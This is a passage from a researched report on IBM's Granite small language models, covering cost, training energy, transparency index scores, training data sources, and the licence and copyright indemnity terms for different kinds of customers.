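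Small models can be good value even without tuning. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested models on medical questions and compared the costs of twelve. Moving from the cheapest efficient model, at 5 cents per thousand questions, to one at 27 cents added 22 percentage points of accuracy. A further sevenfold increase in cost added only 1.5 points. However, most of the smaller models remained well below human experts, which may rule them out for medical use regardless of price.

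For agents, the evidence is still mostly an estimate. *Exstill* (2026) cites 2025 work by Belcak and colleagues, who judged that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the calls to large models in three open agent frameworks. Many of those calls only choose a tool and fill in a fixed form. The estimate supports using small models for parts of an agent's job, and fits Granite's failures when it has to do the whole job alone.

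Granite is a general-purpose model until a customer adapts it. In the first and longest stage of training Granite 4.1, about 59% of the text came from the general web, 20% was code, and 1.5% was domain-specific material. Across all stages, IBM labels only about 0.17 trillion of roughly 15 trillion tokens as domain-specific. The models also store few facts. The three sizes of Granite 4.1 scored between 3.7% and 6.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The company in Krishna's example, which worries about corroding pipelines, would have to supply most of the expertise itself, by fine-tuning the model or giving it documents.

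### Energy

Krishna had already dismissed Manhattan-sized data centres. In December 2025 he said there was "no way" the largest technology companies' spending on data centres made sense, partly because of the energy the centres need (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, in Fortune).

Training a small model doesn't require a one-gigawatt data centre, which would need about the output of a large nuclear reactor. IBM told Stanford that the final training run of Granite 3.0 8B took 832,102 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and 5.66 × 10^23 operations. It multiplied the hours by 700 watts per chip, then by 1.3 for cooling and other overheads, to get 757 megawatt-hours. A one-gigawatt data centre uses that much electricity in 45 minutes. At the average carbon intensity of American electricity, the run produced 295.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The energy and carbon figures are estimated rather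 than metered, and they leave out the power used by the servers' other components.

The final run was a small part of the work. Developing the whole Granite 3.0 family took about 7.7 million GPU-hours, or some 7,000 megawatt-hours and 2,700 tonnes by the same method. IBM used 37% of its computing to test different mixtures of training data and 16% for pre-training itself. The final run accounted for $2 million of the roughly $10 million that IBM says the 8-billion model cost.

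Low training energy doesn't depend on small size alone. DeepSeek-V3 is 84 times as large as Granite 3.0 8B, but its training took only 3.4 times as many chip-hours. At the same power per chip, V3's training would have used about 2,500 megawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt site uses in two and a half hours.

For a popular model, inference takes more computing than training. Training Granite 3.0 8B took as many operations as generating about 35 trillion tokens, and Together AI reportedly serves that many in under three days. In the Stanford report, Granite 3.1 8B generated 128,000 tokens in 25.6 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip handling 256 requests at a time. If the chip drew its maximum of 400 watts throughout, it used about 2.8 watt-hours, or 0.02 watt-hours per thousand tokens, not counting cooling. Each token would take more energy if the chip handled only a few requests at a time.

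Belcak and colleagues estimated that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computing than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. The larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters, so the estimate largely follows the difference in size. It is a poor guide to mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3.5, with 17 billion active parameters, needs only about 2.4 times the computing per token of a dense 7-billion-parameter model, though moving its parameters in and out of memory also takes energy. Measuring both kinds of model with a power meter on the same task would give much better evidence than either estimate.

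Using less energy per answer may not reduce total energy use. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more things. If a small model uses a tenth of the energy per token, total consumption still rises once people use more than ten times as many tokens. Krishna's argument suggests that use is likely to grow, since he offers cheaper models as an alternative to rationing. Even if he is right about how little energy each task needs, people may still build the data centres he thinks are unnecessary.

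## What IBM discloses about Granite and what its indemnity covers

Much of what outsiders know about how IBM trained Granite, including the energy figures, comes from IBM's answers to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Since 2023, the center has scored AI developers on how much they disclose. CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. An indicator might cover a model's main data sources or the energy used to train it, and a company gets one point for each answer that is clear enough.

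*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM a score of 95. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Some of the drop in the average may be because CRFM tightened several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI.

### What went into Granite

IBM earned all of the first 40 points, which cover the data, computing and methods behind a model. Other companies disclose least about their data and computing. But most of IBM's answers to Stanford CRFM describe Granite 3, not the versions it has released since.

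The five largest public sources of training data were FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, which are filtered collections of web pages; pages that IBM crawled itself; and StarCoderdata and GitHub Clean, which are collections of code. IBM also paid licence fees to IEEE, the engineers' association, and to two data companies, Scale and OntoChem. Its contract with a fourth supplier, Webhose, forbids IBM to disclose the payment. IBM doesn't train Granite on what customers type into watsonx.

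IBM's crawler checks every address against robots.txt, the file where website owners list pages they don't want crawled. IBM then removes code that lacks a permissive licence and anything from sites on a blocklist of those known for pirated or harmful content. Later filters remove duplicates, abusive text and low-quality pages, such as those that are almost entirely bullet points.

These steps make it less likely that Granite learned from pirated books, but they don't settle the copyright question. Allowing a website to be crawled does not license its text. IBM also didn't crawl the pages in FineWeb or DCLM-Baseline, which other groups built from a public web archive. Soule and Bergmann's description of the data as "ethically acquired and enterprise-cleared" refers to IBM's own clearance process, not to permission from the authors.

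IBM trained Granite partly on text written by other models. It used two of Mistral's Mixtral models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and two of its own code models to write examples of reasoning, following instructions and using tools. The larger Mixtral has 141 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest Granite model. Part of Granite's skill therefore comes from a much larger model. This complicates Krishna's case a little, because good small models may depend on somebody continuing to pay for big ones. IBM can also filter only the text that Mixtral wrote for it, not the text that Mixtral was trained on.

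Disclosure like this can help a buyer. IBM lists Korean and Arabic among the languages Granite supports, but each made up only about 0.2% of the documents IBM collected, against 80% for English. IBM counted the documents before choosing its final training mixture, so the shares in training may differ. A company in Seoul would still want to test the model carefully in Korean before relying on it.

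IBM does not release Granite's full training data, citing the licences on some of it. It names the datasets, links to the public ones, and has published its recipe for GneissWeb, a filtered set of web pages, so that others can rebuild it. The datasets that IBM labels as its own are not public. IBM has given direct access to the training data only to its subsidiary Red Hat and to Schellman, an audit firm, so others cannot search the whole collection for a particular article or book.

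Schellman audited IBM and certified it under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Soule and Bergmann report that the audit took months and that Granite was the first open family of language models to obtain the certificate. The audit covered IBM's procedures for matters such as accountability and data privacy, and the certificate does not guarantee that a Granite model gives correct answers. IBM also cryptographically signs each Granite 4.0 model, so anyone who downloads the file can confirm that it came from IBM and has not been altered.

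The transparency score is similarly limited because it measures disclosure, not accuracy, safety or respect for copyright. IBM earned one point for explaining that the general public cannot apply for free access to test its models. It earned three more, on questions about the sources, instructions and pay behind human-written data, by stating that it had acquired no new data of that kind. IBM scored 95 even though Granite fails at long programming jobs.

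### What comes with a free download

Under Granite's Apache 2.0 licence, anyone may use the model, change it, sell it or build it into a product without paying IBM. The licence also grants rights to any patents IBM holds on the model, though a user who sues over patents in the model loses those rights. People who pass on copies have to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed.

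IBM licenses Granite under Apache 2.0 with no warranty, not even that the model is free of other people's intellectual property, and accepts almost no liability for damage. IBM cannot license other people's work, so if Granite reproduces a passage from a newspaper, the licence gives the user no right to publish it. Apache 2.0 lets a distributor sell a warranty or an indemnity separately, and IBM does this through its paid products.

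Paying customers accept tighter terms in exchange. IBM's (2025) licence for watsonx Orchestrate On-Prem, its software for building AI agents, prohibits them from extracting any model's parameters or using the bundled IBM models separately. They could download many of those parameters free from Hugging Face, where developers share models.

### From a press release to a contract

IBM first promised to indemnify Granite users on 28 September 2023, when it launched the first Granite models. It extended the "standard intellectual property protection" it gives for hardware and software to its own watsonx models (IBM, 2023). The announcement did not mention the text those models produce, which was an important gap because a customer is more likely to face a complaint about something it has published than about the model it used.

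In October 2025 Soule and Bergmann described IBM's uncapped indemnity for content that Granite generates on watsonx.ai. IBM had already offered a capped indemnity for Mistral Large, which, according to IT-Online, was the first model from another company to receive one.

IBM's indemnity rests on a base agreement and on terms for each product, with the product terms taking priority where the two differ. IBM's *Client Relationship Agreement for G-Cloud 15* (2025), the version for British public bodies, limits IBM's total liability to 125% of what the customer paid, counting at most 12 months of recurring charges, but exempts payments to third parties over infringement. If someone claims that an IBM product infringes a patent or copyright, IBM will defend the customer and pay whatever a court finally awards or IBM agrees to in a settlement. *IBM CRA Certified Contract*, a review of IBM's standard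 agreement by the contract-rating company TermScout, lists the same exemption from the liability limit. In its March documentation, IBM (2025) treats its models on watsonx.ai as part of the cloud service, which brings them under the indemnity.

For output, the Orchestrate licence has the most detailed wording. Orchestrate includes watsonx.ai as a component, so its terms are a good guide to what a watsonx.ai customer can expect. They are not conclusive, because watsonx.ai also has a service description of its own. A "covered model" is either one that IBM developed or one from another company that IBM names as indemnified. IBM protects a customer against patent and copyright claims over a covered model's output if the customer:

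- was paying for the product or model when it generated the output;
- had switched on all the filters and logs that IBM recommends or supplies, and hands over the records;
- was using a supported version of the model;
- was using the model for a purpose that the contract allows;
- takes reasonable steps that IBM asks for, which may include no longer using the output;
- had no reasonable basis to know that its material or the output was likely to infringe.

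IBM's *Models*, a page about its document-conversion product Docling, lists uncapped indemnity for IBM's models and capped indemnity for certain others, and includes models available from watsonx.ai in the scheme. IBM doesn't give the amount of the cap there, so a customer would have to ask. The Orchestrate licence doesn't mention separate caps.

"Uncapped" also applies only to what IBM pays the person who makes the claim. Suppose a company prints a product manual that Granite wrote, and a publisher objects to several pages. IBM would pay the publisher's damages, but it could ask the company to withdraw the manual, and under the British agreement it would not compensate the company for lost sales. The indemnity covers only patents and copyright, so it excludes claims over trademarks, trade secrets or defamation.

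A careless customer could fail to meet the condition about filters and logs. IBM told Stanford that it does not log what customers send to models on watsonx, so customers have to keep the records that their defence may depend on. IBM's March 2025 documentation told users of one Granite code model to turn off the guardrails when they ran it in Prompt Lab, a watsonx.ai tool. A customer who followed that advice might later have to argue that it had met the condition.

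### Four customers

How far these terms protect a company depends on how it gets the model and what it does with it.

| Customer | Does IBM cover the output? | Is there a cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays to use Granite on watsonx.ai | Yes, for use inside the company | No |
| Runs Granite parameters downloaded free | No | Not applicable |
| Fine-tunes Granite on its own data | Unclear | Unclear |
| Uses another company's model on watsonx.ai | Only for models IBM names, and only for some tasks | Yes |

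Paying Granite customers have the best protection, but the Orchestrate wording limits it to use "within Licensee's enterprise". That clearly covers an insurer summarising its own claims files. It is less clear whether it covers an insurer's chatbot that answers the public, since the people reading the output are outside the company. IBM's 2023 announcement gave "tailored responses to customer inquiries" as an example use of Granite, so a customer could reasonably expect cover but would be wise to get that in writing.

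IBM's indemnity does not cover Granite models that customers download free from sites such as Hugging Face, according to its *Supported foundation models in watsonx.ai*, even though the model may be identical to the one on watsonx.ai. IBM also sells watsonx.ai as software that customers run on their own machines, and the on-premises edition of *Supported foundation models in watsonx.ai* extends the indemnity to all the IBM models in that software. Coverage therefore depends on whether the customer pays IBM rather than on where the model runs. A bank that buys the software can keep its data in its own building and still have IBM's protection.

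Fine-tuning is the hardest case, and it matters most for Krishna's argument, since he wants companies to adapt small models to their own work. If the customer's training data cause the infringement, IBM can refuse to pay, because the base agreement excludes claims that arise from a customer's material. If the infringement comes from what Granite had already learned, coverage depends on whether the tuned model is still one that IBM "developed". IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* (2025) describes fine-tuning as a process that "results in a completely new model", which would favor IBM in a dispute. But the same update introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, so a customer could argue that the tuned model still contains the covered one.

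The answer may also depend on which contract the customer signed. TermScout's *IBM Cloud Services Agreement Review & Rating* says that IBM's indemnity excludes claims resulting from modifications, combinations with other products or outdated versions. The British agreement does not expressly exclude modifications, but it does exclude items that IBM did not provide. A company can avoid the question by leaving the model unchanged and supplying its documents in the prompt, though IBM would still not indemnify it for infringing material in those documents.

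A customer using another company's model should first check whether IBM lists it as indemnified. IBM's *Foundation model terms of use in watsonx.ai* (2024) classes some models on the platform as non-IBM products, which the base agreement excludes unless the product terms include them. Even for a model that IBM names, the Orchestrate licence covers only analysing, summarising or classifying the customer's material and extracting information from it. Writing an advertisement or new software from scratch is riskier because the output is less closely tied to text the customer supplied, and IBM leaves that risk with the customer.

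IBM doesn't mention anyone claiming under the indemnity in its announcements or terms. Until someone makes a claim or IBM clarifies the wording, customers have to guess how the indemnity would apply to a public chatbot or a fine-tuned model.

### Whether indemnity favours small models

IBM has used the indemnity to sell Granite. Rob Thomas, its head of software, presented the indemnity in 2024 as something that set IBM apart, according to CRN's *IBM AI Updates Include Granite 3.0, Watsonx Upgrades*. Similar commitments were not unusual by then. Microsoft had announced a copyright commitment for its Copilot products three weeks before IBM made its promise in September 2023, and Google followed that October with cover for both training data and output.

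The companies that sell the best-known frontier models offer indemnities too. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in which Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims over its models' output or training data. The clause covers any intellectual property right, so on paper it is broader than IBM's promise, which covers only patents and copyright. OpenAI indemnifies business customers and developers who pay for its models. The exclusions ConductAtlas lists resemble IBM's. OpenAI will not pay if the customer knew about the infringement, switched off safety features, lacked rights to the input, or modified the service or combined it with other products. It also excludes trademark claims and the output of third-party offerings.

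A company that worries about copyright has no particular reason to choose a small model. Its protection depends mainly on whether it pays a supplier that is willing to indemnify it, and the size of the model hardly matters in these contracts. This complicates Krishna's 2026 version of the argument, in which companies run open-weight models on infrastructure they control. A company that downloads DeepSeek's or Z.ai's model for free will usually bear the legal risk itself, and should add that risk to the cost when it compares the model with a frontier service that includes an indemnity.

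Granite is a partial exception, because a customer can get open weights, disclosure and an indemnity from the same supplier. It is inexpensive even with the indemnity. On watsonx.ai, IBM lists the 32-billion-parameter Granite 4.0 model at about 6 cents per million input tokens and 27 cents per million output tokens. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b costs about two and a half times as much on the same platform, and Mistral Large 3 costs seven to ten times as much.

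IBM's openness about its data also makes its indemnity more useful, because it may make IBM's customers easier to sue. IBM has named FineWeb as a source, so a publisher can search that public collection for its own articles and cite what it finds in a complaint. With a more secretive developer, the publisher would first have to get the same information through a court.
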